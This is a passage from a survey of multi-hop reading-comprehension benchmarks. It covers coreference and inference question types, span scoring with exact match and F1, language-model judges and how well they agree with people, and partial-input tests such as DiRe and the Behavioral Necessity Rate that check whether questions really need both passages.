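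The objection doesn't apply to the "Pistol Pete" question, because a program that only matches words can't tell the winner from the loser. But "Martin beat Sampras" and "Sampras lost to Martin" mean the same thing. Bhagat and Hovy would call this converse substitution, a kind of paraphrase. The reader has to understand the verb but doesn't have to infer anything the sentence leaves out.

The Cambodian question requires coreference, because the answer depends on which of the two men led the party, but after that only a simple choice remains. Only the question about the MCP and UDF requires a conclusion that neither passage states, and that conclusion is likely but not certain. By this reading, five of the 14 questions printed in the paper require a further step after the coreference is resolved, and in three of those five the step is only to infer one side's loss from the other's win.

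### Testing coreference directly: Quoref

Questions meant to require inference across passages may mostly test coreference. *Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tests coreference deliberately, with more than 24,000 questions on 4,700 Wikipedia paragraphs. About 40% of the paragraphs are film plots, which mention many characters. Crowd workers had to find two or more expressions in a paragraph that refer to the same thing, then write a question that a reader could answer only by knowing this. They could submit a question only if a BERT model trained on SQuAD got it wrong.

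Dasigi and colleagues examined 100 questions and found that 78 required coreference. Readers could answer the other 22 without it. For example, one paragraph mentions only one city, Bristol, and later states that "the city was bombed", so a reader can name the bombed city without linking the two expressions. Ten of the 100 questions also required common sense. In one case, the paragraph never states that Fania, the mother of Arieh's son, was his wife, so a reader asked how Arieh's wife died must infer it.

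The best model in 2019 scored 70.5% F1, while the researchers scored 93.4% on a sample of 400 questions. Newer models soon narrowed the gap. Wu and colleagues reported 84.7% for a system called TASE, but doubted that this reflected skill at coreference. A model they trained on only the sentence most similar to each question still answered 50.7% of the development questions. For example, the sentence "Frankie calls up his employers to tell them he wants to quit the job" answers a question about who wants to quit.

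They then had a student write 200 new questions on the same paragraphs. The two expressions had to be in different sentences, and the paragraphs had to contain many names and pronouns, which gave models more candidates to confuse. TASE fell from 84.1% on the original development questions to 66.5% on the new ones. Training it first on questions made from a coreference dataset raised its score on the new questions to 73.0% and barely changed its score on the original ones, which suggests that the new questions depend more on coreference. But the one-sentence model still solved 35% of them, and one student's habits may account for part of the difference.

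### Testing several sentences at once: MultiRC

MultiRC questions require several sentences, but the benchmark doesn't specify how those sentences must connect. In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) showed each of 871 paragraphs to five crowd workers and asked them to write questions that no single sentence could answer and list the sentences needed. Other workers then saw each question with one of those sentences at a time, and the researchers dropped the question if a majority thought any one sentence was enough. This removed about 3,700 questions and left 5,825. A third group wrote the answer options, and a fourth checked the result.

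When Khashabi and colleagues applied this check to about 60 questions labeled in MCTest as needing several sentences, about half needed only one.

Each question in MultiRC has about five answer options, any number of which may be correct, and only 35% of the correct options appear word for word in the paragraph. Humans scored 84.3% F1 on the test questions, compared with 66.7% for a simple program based mainly on word overlap and 47.1% for random choice.

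In one MultiRC paragraph, Mary Murdock finds a bleeding man in her garage and hits him with a golf club. Later sentences identify the missing man as Timothy Emser and report that "He stalks Mary many ways." When asked who is stalking Mary, a reader should choose both "Timothy" and "The man she hit". This takes more than one sentence to answer, but it mostly requires recognizing that "a bleeding man", "the missing man" and "He" refer to the same person. Two annotators who labeled 60 MultiRC questions found that a large share needed coreference, usually between people or things and sometimes between events. A question can therefore require several sentences, or two passages, without requiring a conclusion that the text doesn't state.

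### Asking a language model for bridging questions

Since the types are hard to separate in existing questions, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, tried to have a model write each type on request. They define bridging broadly, as any inference that connects information in a text, and divide it into four types for school reading tests:

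- Pronominal questions ask directly what a pronoun refers to.
- Pronominal bridging questions use a pronoun to join sentences. If ships have carried passengers since prehistoric times and "That is the first kind of public transportation", what was the first kind?
- Text-connecting questions join two stated facts, usually through a noun phrase. Public transportation is good for the environment because it means fewer cars, and fewer cars make less pollution.
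- Gap-filling questions need outside knowledge. White pizza probably gets its name from having no tomato sauce, which a reader can work out only by knowing that the sauce is red.

Two of the researchers used this scheme to classify 192 expert-written questions from an existing test, and 51% of the questions needed some kind of bridging. Pronominal bridging was the most common type, at 24%, and text-connecting made up 10%.

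The three researchers then gave GPT-4o example questions and asked it to write new ones on ten passages, covering every type except the plain pronominal one. They rated all 357 results and judged 93.8% good enough for use in schools, but only 42.6% were of the type requested. With the best of the four prompts, GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of gap-filling requests, 53% of pronominal bridging requests and 24% of text-connecting requests. About a third of its questions needed little or no inference. For example, it offered "Where can people buy doughnuts?" as a text-connecting question, although the passage lists doughnut shops among the places that sell them. Newer models may follow such instructions better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

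The text-connecting type is the closest of the four to what a two-passage benchmark tests, since it joins two stated facts without relying on outside knowledge. It was the hardest for the model, and the researchers had similar trouble when writing the examples. They also found the types hard to judge. In the first round, pairs of raters agreed 87% to 90% of the time on whether a question was good, but only about 70% of the time on whether it was of the requested type. Agreement on type rose to between 85% and 94% after each rater reviewed the questions on which the other two had disagreed with them.

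## Scoring the answer as a span

Benchmark designers want answers to be spans mainly because a computer can check at once whether two strings match, whereas people often disagree about which kind of inference a question needs. Rajpurkar and colleagues consider easy scoring an important benefit of the format, and Wadhwa and colleagues kept it for ParallelQA because it makes evaluation "easy and objective".

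A span answer also always appears in the text, so anyone can check the stored answer against the passage. Guessing is harder too, because there is no list of options. When Rajpurkar and colleagues had a program pick a random phrase from each paragraph, it matched a stored answer on only 1.3% of SQuAD's test questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Exact match and F1

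Scoring starts with normalization, which removes differences that shouldn't matter. SQuAD's program lowercases the model's answer and the stored answer, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduces extra spaces to one, so "The UN." matches "un". But deleting punctuation also removes minus signs and decimal points, so 2.5 and 25 become the same answer.

Exact match is 1 if the two normalized answers are identical and 0 if they are not. F1 gives partial credit. If the model's answer has m words, the stored answer has n, and they have c words in common, then

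precision = c / m, recall = c / n,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (m + n).

Precision falls when the model adds words, and recall falls when it leaves words out.

One ParallelQA question asks where in Bosnia the UN set an exclusion zone. If the stored answer is "eastern Bosnian enclave of Gorazde", which has five words, three possible answers score as follows:

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
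|---|---|---|---|---|
| eastern Bosnian enclave of Gorazde | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| eastern Bosnian enclave | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gorazde | 1/1 | 1/5 | 0.33 | 0 |

"Gorazde" is the better of the two shorter answers because it names the place, but it gets less than half the credit of "eastern Bosnian enclave". F1 gives every matching word equal weight, however informative it is. It can even reward a wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model answering "a dog in the garden" when the stored answer is "a cat in the garden". After the articles are removed, two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67, twice the score for "Gorazde".

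Many benchmarks reduce the problem by storing several answers to each question. The scoring program compares the model's answer with each of them, keeps the best score, and averages these scores over all questions. If a second worker had marked "Gorazde", a model that gave that answer would get full marks on both measures. "Eastern Bosnian enclave" would stay at 0.75, because it has no words in common with the new answer.

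### Why people score below 100%

Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring the second stored answer to each question against the others. On the test set of the first version of SQuAD, people got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out. For example, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" score 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1 against each other.

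The human score therefore partly measures how consistently people mark an answer's boundaries. On the development questions, human F1 was 93.9% for dates but 82.4% for verb phrases, which have a less obvious start and end.

This method also puts people at a slight disadvantage, because the program compares a model's answer with every stored answer but a person's with one fewer, and an extra stored answer can raise the best score but never lower it. The BERT ensemble beat the human scores on SQuAD 1.1 by five points on exact match but only two on F1. One would expect that pattern if the model had learned where workers tend to place answer boundaries from the training questions, though the pattern doesn't prove that it did.

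### What a span cannot ask

Many conclusions drawn from two passages appear in neither. Zeng and colleagues give an example from DROP, a benchmark that requires arithmetic. The passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. The answer, $4.3 million, is nowhere in the text. The Malawi question about the MCP and UDF can have a span answer only because its unstated conclusion, that the UDF won, identifies a party named in one of the passages. Asking why the UDF won, or whether the result was surprising, would require a different format. HotpotQA avoids this limit by allowing yes/no answers, and ROPES by letting the model copy words from the question.

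Spans can also be easier to guess than the 1.3% figure suggests. If a question begins with "when" and the passages contain one date, a reader can find the answer from its type alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression model scored 72.1% F1 on dates and 34.3% on clauses, and they attribute its success on dates and numbers to the small number of plausible candidates. A reader who knows nothing about Malawi can get the MCP and UDF question right half the time by guessing, as with most ROPES questions. A better estimate of chance for a question is therefore one divided by the number of spans that would make sense as its answer, not by the number of spans in the text.

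The span format also adds a difficulty unrelated to inference. The logistic regression chose the right sentence for 79.3% of the development questions but matched a stored answer exactly for only 40.0%. Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span within the sentence.

### Spans, options and free text

Zeng and colleagues classified 57 reading-comprehension tasks. About 30% take their answers from spans of the text and about 47% offer a list of options. The two formats can overlap, as in WikiHop, where every option appears in the passages.

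| | Multiple choice | Span | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Compare the chosen option | Compare words | A person or a second model |
| Chance of a lucky guess | One in the number of options | One in the number of sensible spans | Low, unless the answer is yes or no |
| Unstated conclusions | Allowed | Only if the text contains the words | Allowed |
| Typical marking problem | Credit for ruling out weak options | Boundary errors | Correct answers in unexpected words |

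Multiple choice can test any conclusion the writer can put into words, but the writer must invent wrong options that tempt a reader who has not reached that conclusion. Free text avoids guessing but is hard to mark automatically. Researchers have borrowed measures such as ROUGE from summarization and BLEU from translation. These count the words or runs of words that an answer shares with the stored one. They have the same weakness as F1 and fail most often on answers that people wrote in their own words, which make up 30% of the answers in DuoRC.

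### When the model answers in a sentence

General language models tend to answer in sentences even when the stored answer is a span. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) calculates that, when the stored answer is "Sweden", the response "Sweden" has an F1 of 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" has an F1 of 0.40. Dropping the article, as SQuAD's program does, raises the second score only to 0.50. The same paper tested GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, with three different instructions on how to answer. The model's average F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% or 52.9%, depending only on the instruction.

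Exact-match scoring can reverse the ranking of two models. In a 2025 study of span benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that Qwen 2 7B scored 41.2% on HotpotQA by exact match, while the much larger Qwen 2 72B scored 38.4%. When another language model re-marked the answers that exact match had rejected, the larger model led by 91.5% to 82.4%.

A language model used in this way is called a judge. It usually receives the question, the stored answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Papers from 2026 vary in how they score answers. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark on reading documents with distractors, uses a judge for its main score and reports exact match and F1 as secondary measures that anyone can reproduce. *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) does the reverse, because exact match and F1 don't depend on the choice of judge. *State-Centric Decision Process*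 (2026) reports only exact match and F1 for HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The scoring method matters when comparing published results. In *ConRAG* (2026), a rerun of the existing system LogicRAG scored 54.1% by string matching and 62.0% by a judge.

Scores from string matching can still rank systems correctly if the systems answer in a similar style. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, a GPT-5 judge gave higher scores than F1 but ranked the test conditions in the same order. *CUS-QA* (2025), whose answers are mostly names, reports that word-overlap measures agreed closely with human judgments of whole systems but less closely with judgments of single answers.

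### How often judges agree with people

In three recent studies, people marked the same answers that the automatic methods scored. Ho and colleagues took 200 questions from Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, discarded those whose stored answer was wrong, and had one person mark each of the 1,288 answers that eight models gave to the rest.

Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 answers for *Revisiting NLI* by giving five models 120 questions from each of five benchmarks, including SQuAD and HotpotQA. Three people voted on each answer.

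*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) uses quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. Five native speakers rated 400 answers from 1 to 5.

| Study | Statistic | Exact match | F1 | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Correlation with people | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Akkiraju and colleagues | Rank correlation with people | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
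| Balamurali and Cheng | Same verdict as people | – | 28.5% | 56.2% to 83.6% |

Model judges came closer to human opinion than string matching did in all three studies. F1 agreed with people only 28.5% of the time because Balamurali and Cheng counted an answer as correct only if its F1 was above 0.5, which a full sentence almost never reaches against a short stored answer. Their figures imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people that often. GPT-4o's 83.6% agreement beats that baseline, but by less than the comparison with F1 suggests.

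Balamurali and Cheng combined a model trained to decide whether one statement entails another with a check for whether the stored answer appears word for word in the response. The combination is much smaller than GPT-4o but did as well, agreeing with people on 84.5% of the answers.

Because raw agreement depends on how many answers are correct, many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

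κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judge models with human markers on 1,994 items. The markers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801, and 27 of the models reached a similar level. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with three graduate students on 90% to 93% of answers, with kappas from 0.815 to 0.877, and ranked four leading models in the same order as the students did.

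In *ListQA* (2026), where each answer is a list of items, people marked 3,313 items. The judge agreed with them on 92.8% (kappa 0.793), more often than a word-overlap measure did.

### Where judges go wrong

The choice of judge can change the scores. When Akkiraju and colleagues replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-12B, 46% of the scores for the same 2,001 answers fell and 21% rose. The smaller judge gave the lowest mark to "March 23" because the stored answer was "March twenty-three". Gemini's measured agreement with people may also be somewhat overstated, since the team had revised the judge's instructions to increase it.

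Answers that contain more or less than the stored one are hard to score with a judge as well as with F1. The scores from Ho and colleagues' best judge had a correlation of 0.90 with people's scores when the answers were numbers, but only 0.35 when they were jobs. Asked what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, one model listed five professions, including the stored answer, "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the human marker did not. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark on legislation, agreed with people 88.3% of the time but tended to reject answers that were more specific than a brief stored answer.

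A judge may also ignore the stored answer and mark from memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct stored answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark against the replacements. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four benchmarks. Most errors were rejections of answers that matched the replacement. This matters for any reading benchmark that changes facts in its passages to stop models from answering from memory, because the judge may mark by the original facts.

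Giving the judge the passages doesn't necessarily help. Ho and colleagues' best judge agreed more closely with people when it did not see the passages, with a correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.85. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a revision of a long-document benchmark, withholds the documents so that the judge cannot make up a new correct answer. Zhang also instructs the judge to reject a response that lists several possible answers, even if one is right, but does not report how often this judge agrees with people.

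No scoring method that relies on the stored answer can correct a wrong one. Ho and colleagues had to discard 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the stored answers were wrong. Zhang corrected 106 of 1,082 entries, which he found by checking questions that a strong system answered confidently but was marked wrong on. Such errors lower strong models' scores the most, since a weak model would have missed the question anyway.

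A judge can mark the explanation as well as the final answer. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a judge and two people each checked 500 written explanations of answers to MuSiQue questions. They agreed most on whether the answer followed from the reasoning (96.2% agreement, kappa 0.86) and least on whether the explanation cited the right passages (90.0%, kappa 0.70).

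## Testing whether both passages are needed

Exact match, F1 and model judges all compare only the final answer with the stored one, so a model that answers correctly while ignoring one passage scores the same as a model that connected the two. To find out whether a question needs both passages, researchers use partial-input tests, in which they remove part of the input and test the model again. They have removed the question, all of the text, one passage, or single sentences, and what they can conclude depends on what they removed.

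### Without the question or without the text

The crudest version of this test removes either the question or the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied it to five benchmarks. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. For the passage-only test, they kept the passage but paired it with a randomly chosen question. They then trained existing networks on the altered data to see how well the networks could still do.

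One of the five, Who-did-What, uses pairs of news articles about the same events. The question is the opening sentence of one article with a person's name removed, and the model picks the missing name from a short list after reading the other article. A network given both the article and the question got 67.0% right. It got 52.2% when a random question replaced the real one and 41.8% without the article. The list has 3.5 names on average, so guessing would give roughly 29%. The article alone therefore accounted for about 60% of the network's gain over guessing.

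Other benchmarks did worse at requiring the full text. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, one network scored higher with only the 21st sentence (55.7%) than with all 21 (52.5%).

SQuAD looked sound by comparison. A network that normally scored 79.1% F1 fell to 14.8% without the real question and to 4.0% without the passage, and Kaushik and Lipton said SQuAD was designed with unusual care. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) objected to such verdicts because a low score shows only that one model failed to find a usable pattern in the part it saw. The whole input may still contain a trivial pattern that neither part shows.

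One constructed example adds a code word to each sentence in SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Code word A in the first sentence means "entails" if the second has B, "contradicts" if it has F and "neither" if it has D. The other code words work the same way. A model that sees only one sentence learns nothing from its code word, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

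Lexical matching needs both the question and the passage because it compares them. SQuAD could therefore pass Kaushik and Lipton's two tests even though picking the passage sentence most similar to the question finds the answer about four times in five.

A high score on partial input shows that a model could succeed without the missing part, but a model given the full input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and a related benchmark. On SNLI, a model that saw only the second sentence scored 70%, and a model that saw both scored 91%. They then picked examples that a model could solve from partial input and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one example, the original first sentence had a girl walking an ox through a green field. The rewrite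 has her riding it across the Sahara, which makes the second sentence, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", true.

A model that relied on the second sentence alone would have kept its old answer, but the full model usually switched to the new one. It was right 75% to 90% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of label change. On the eighth, from "neither" to "entails", it was right only 42% of the time, so it still relied partly on clues in the second sentence.

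### Asking a language model without the text

Researchers can run the question-only test on a current language model without training it, by asking the question and leaving out the text. But the result now means something different, because Kaushik and Lipton's networks mostly learned patterns in each benchmark, whereas a language model can also draw on facts from its pre-training.

The scores therefore depend heavily on the model. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four small open models answered between 2.8% and 9.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly without the text. Kim and colleagues measured 29.4% for GPT-4o-mini, and *From Crawled to Published* reports 67% for gpt-5-mini. The samples and marking methods differ, so these figures do not rank the models precisely. Still, a low no-text score from an old model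 is weak evidence that a new one will also score low.

Scores also depend on whether the instructions let a model reply "unanswerable". The same small models answered 2% to 6% of questions correctly in the first version of SQuAD and 52% to 56% in the second. The second version includes many questions that the passage does not answer, and the instructions allowed that reply, so a model can score well by giving it every time.

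Some benchmark builders now use the test to filter questions. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, three models from two families answered all 1,604 draft questions without the case files. The builders flagged a question if at least two of the three models answered it correctly, and the final set has 1,414 questions. These models score low on the final set without the files because the builders selected questions that they mostly failed. A model with a better memory could still answer the remaining questions without the files.

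The no-text test also does not detect partial memory. A model may know that Thom Yorke sings for Radiohead but not when he was born. It fails the question with no text but can answer it from the article on Yorke alone, without needing the article on the band. To catch this, the tester has to remove one passage and leave the other.

### One passage at a time

Lin and colleagues tested ROPES by deleting the background passage, which lowered their model's score by 15 points on the development set. The most thorough early study was *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019), which tested HotpotQA. Its model, a version of BERT, reads the question with one passage at a time, so nothing in one passage can affect how it reads another. For each of the ten passages, the model proposes an answer and scores how likely it is that the passage contains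 no answer. The final answer comes from the passage with the lowest score.

It scored 67.08% F1. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which was free to combine passages, scored 69.76%.

Min and colleagues then had graduate students in natural language processing answer 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten passages, and another saw nine, without the supporting passage that did not contain the answer. F1 was 87.37% with all ten and 82.06% with nine. Chance could explain part of the five-point gap, since the groups had different readers and there were only 200 questions. Either way, readers did almost as well without a passage that the question's writer had marked as necessary. They may have filled some gaps from general knowledge, as language models do.

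To see why, they went through 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Finding | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages needed | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught; the distractors include other universities |
| Distractors too weak | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer; only one actress in the ten passages held such a post |
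| Question says more than necessary | 26% | The "father of modern American shipbuilding" who founded Kaiser Ventures; the company had one founder |
| Only one step to begin with | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison |
| Stored answer wrong or ambiguous | 4% | – |

Yang and colleagues' estimate of 92% was much higher mainly because they asked whether the intended solution used several paragraphs, not whether a reader could answer without one of them. Their sample included comparison questions.

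### The bonobo question

One of Min and colleagues' examples asks for the former name of an animal. The question identifies the animal only as the one whose habitat a nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, protects. The intended route has two hops:

1. The passage on the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, says that it protects the habitat of bonobo apes.
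2. The passage on the bonobo says that people formerly called it the pygmy chimpanzee.

HotpotQA picks its eight distractors by shared words, so "réserve naturelle" led to passages about nature reserves in French-speaking areas. Four describe protected areas in France, Louisiana and Guadeloupe. Another describes a French commune known for its fossils, and the other three describe a reserve and two islets around Saint Barthélemy in the Caribbean. One islet has goats, but none of the eight passages is about an animal.

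A reader can therefore answer the question easily without the Lomako passage. The answer must be an animal's old name, and the only passage about an animal gives one. The bridge entity, the bonobo, is the only candidate. With one distractor about another species whose name has changed, the reader would have needed to find out which animal lives in the reserve.

The sentence about the reserve shares the most words with the question but does not contain the answer, so lexical matching would not have exposed the problem. The sentence-retrieval test would classify the question as hard.

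Knowing what type of answer a question asks for can be enough to find the answer. Min and colleagues cut every question down to five words starting from the question word, and their model's F1 fell only from 67.08% to 52.13%. One question about the bonobo became "What is the former name", and only one of its ten passages uses the word "formerly".

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one passage. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% always need both passages, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" Their model scored 54.46% F1 on these, close to chance for a choice between two. Another 36% need both passages only for some answers. For example, a reader asked whether two things are both magazines can answer no after learning that one of them is not. The remaining classified questions, 17% of the total, need only one passage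 whatever the answer, and the model scored 70.54% on them.

### Harder distractors

To test whether weak distractors were the problem, Min and colleagues chose new ones. For each question, they took 50 Wikipedia passages that shared words with it and kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain an answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. With the new distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.08% to 46.84%.

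Most of the drop came from unfamiliarity, because the model had trained on the old distractors. After retraining on the new kind, it scored 60.10%, though it still could not combine passages. Restricting the new distractors to passages about the same type of thing as the supporting ones lowered the original model's score further, to 40.73%, and retraining brought it back to 58.42%. A lower score after a change of distractors is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark now requires both passages. The fair test is to take a model that cannot combine passages, train it on the new version, and then measure its score.

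Adding more distractors did not solve the problem either. With 500 retrieved passages plus the two supporting ones, the single-passage model still scored 53.12%. With only the 500 retrieved passages, it scored 39.12%, largely because the search often failed to find the supporting passages.

### One sentence at a time

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tests a model that scores each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence. The top-scoring sentence contained the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions, 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 88.0% of SQuAD questions, compared with 6.5%, 5.4% and 22.1% for a sentence picked at random.

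One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is meant to connect the family to the Oberoi Group, then the Oberoi Group to Delhi. But the answer sentence, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", repeats most of the question. The test is somewhat generous, because the model does not have to choose among the several plausible answers a sentence can contain.

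Chen and Durrett also trained a model on only WikiHop's questions and answer options. It got 59.7% right, more than one published system that read the passages (56.0%) and not far behind the best they compared (64.8%). The simple rule that WikiHop's builders had used to check for this weakness scored only 38.8%, so a better model exposed much more of it, as Feng and colleagues warn can happen. The options can give away the answer, as in a question about a person's employer where only one option is an organization.

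A list of answer options can let a model score well without the passages. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into multiple choice by adding nine random names from the passages to each correct answer. A model without the passages then scored 68.01%, while two models with them scored 68.75% and 70.01%. Adding more options lowered all three scores but left them close together. Questions answered with a span of text are harder to exploit this way.

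### Disconnected reasoning

Because these tests used models that cannot connect passages, they show that a benchmark allows shortcuts, but not that a stronger model takes them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test for disconnected reasoning, which means reaching the answer without using one piece of evidence to interpret another. The test works on any model, as long as the benchmark marks the supporting passages.

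One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A reader can take the year from the first passage and look for it in the second. But if the text mentions only one country gaining independence at a stated time, a model can pick India without knowing when the Cold War began.

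For a question with two supporting passages, the DiRe test has three steps:

1. Remove the first supporting passage, leave everything else, and record the model's answer a₁ and its confidence s(a₁).
2. Put the first passage back, remove the second, and record a₂ and s(a₂).
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.

If the answer that remains is correct, the model can answer the question by disconnected reasoning, because it never saw both supporting passages at once. In the Cold War example, the model confidently answers India when the Cold War passage is missing and guesses less confidently when the India passage is missing, so the combined answer is India. With more than two supporting passages, the test covers every way of dividing them into two groups (three ways for three passages, seven for four), and a correct answer from any one division is enough to show that the model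 can answer by disconnected reasoning.

For each question, Trivedi and colleagues attribute the lower of a model's normal F1 and its DiRe F1 to disconnected reasoning, and the rest of its normal F1 to combining facts. For example, if a model scores 1.0 with the full text and 0.67 on the DiRe test, they would attribute 0.67 to disconnected reasoning and 0.33 to combining facts. They then average each part over all the questions.

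XLNet, a large network of BERT's generation, scored 71.9% F1 on HotpotQA's answers. Only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the part of the score that could be earned without combining facts from both passages, about the same as for the much simpler network that Yang and colleagues published with the benchmark. Under a stricter score that also required the right supporting passages, XLNet beat the simpler network by 14 points, but the part attributed to combining facts grew by only 3, so most of the apparent progress on the benchmark came from better shortcuts.

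The models had never seen questions with a supporting passage missing, which might itself have affected their scores. Trivedi and colleagues therefore repeated the test after a little extra training on such questions, and the results hardly changed. They also tested a model that reads one passage at a time, and it scored almost the same on the DiRe test as on the normal benchmark, as expected if the test detects what it is meant to.

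Training XLNet directly on the incomplete texts also tested the benchmark itself, and the model reached 59.8% F1 on the answers. It did even better at identifying the supporting passages (91.2%), because it could recognize each one separately. HotpotQA's extra credit for finding the evidence therefore does little to prevent shortcuts.

One remedy is to test whether a model can tell when a needed passage is missing. Trivedi and colleagues turned each question into a group of three, one with both supporting passages and two with a different one removed. A model gets credit for its answer only if it also labels all three texts correctly as sufficient or insufficient. XLNet's highest score without combining information from the two passages fell from 59.8% to 40.7%.

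The test can err in both directions. A model that normally connects the passages may guess when one is missing, and the test will then count a lucky guess as disconnected reasoning. The test also penalizes a model that has already learned the missing fact, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. It misses a shortcut if the model assigns more confidence to its wrong answer than to its right one.

### Deleting evidence from current models

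Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, published in September, removed evidence from the texts that current language models read. Their measure needs no confidence scores. They give the model the full text first and keep only the questions it gets right. Then they remove one piece of evidence at a time and count how often the answer becomes wrong. The Behavioral Necessity Rate is

BNR = (1 / |I⁺|) · Σ (1 / |Hᵢ|) · Σ (1 − Dᵢₕ).

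The first sum runs over I⁺, the set of questions the model answered correctly with the full text. The second sum runs over Hᵢ, the set of evidence pieces for question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without piece h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers three of four questions correctly with the full text. The calculation excludes the fourth. The first question has two pieces of evidence, and removing either one makes the answer wrong, so it contributes 2/2 = 1. The second also has two, but removing only one of them makes the answer wrong, so it contributes 1/2. The third has three, and again only one removal makes the answer wrong, so it contributes 1/3. The BNR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or about 61%. Each of the three questions counts equally, however many pieces of evidence it has.

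Tao and colleagues audited five existing benchmarks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the others. Two of the five are adversarial. FalseCoTQA, here applied to MuSiQue questions, adds false chains of reasoning to the text. Plausible Distractors gives HotpotQA questions extra passages that form a complete but wrong chain. The table gives averages over the three models.

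| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, other text removed | Accuracy, one piece of evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

The fourth column is a control. Deleting any text might affect a model's accuracy, so Tao and colleagues also removed a similar amount of text that did not support the answer. Accuracy barely changed except on FalseCoTQA, where it fell by four points, so the losses in the last column come mainly from the missing evidence.

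HotpotQA's BNR is only 16.6%, whereas it would be 50% if every question needed the passage with the answer but not the one with the bridge entity. A question with two pieces of evidence contributes at least 1/2 if removing either piece matters, so neither removal can have mattered for at least two thirds of the correctly answered questions.

The adversarial sets did better, but BNR is an average, so a value near 50% could mean that every question needs one of its two passages, or that half need both and the other half neither. The comparison with the ordinary sets is also rough, because the questions differ. Still, the models were slightly more accurate on Plausible Distractors than on HotpotQA, even though the BNR of Plausible Distractors was almost three times as high. Accuracy measures how difficult the questions are, but not how much they depend on the evidence. The results led Tao and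 colleagues to rebuild MuSiQue questions so that each piece of evidence would matter.

### Why an answer survives

A model can still answer correctly after the evidence is removed because it has memorized the answer, because other text supports the answer, or because it guesses well. BNR does not distinguish among these causes.

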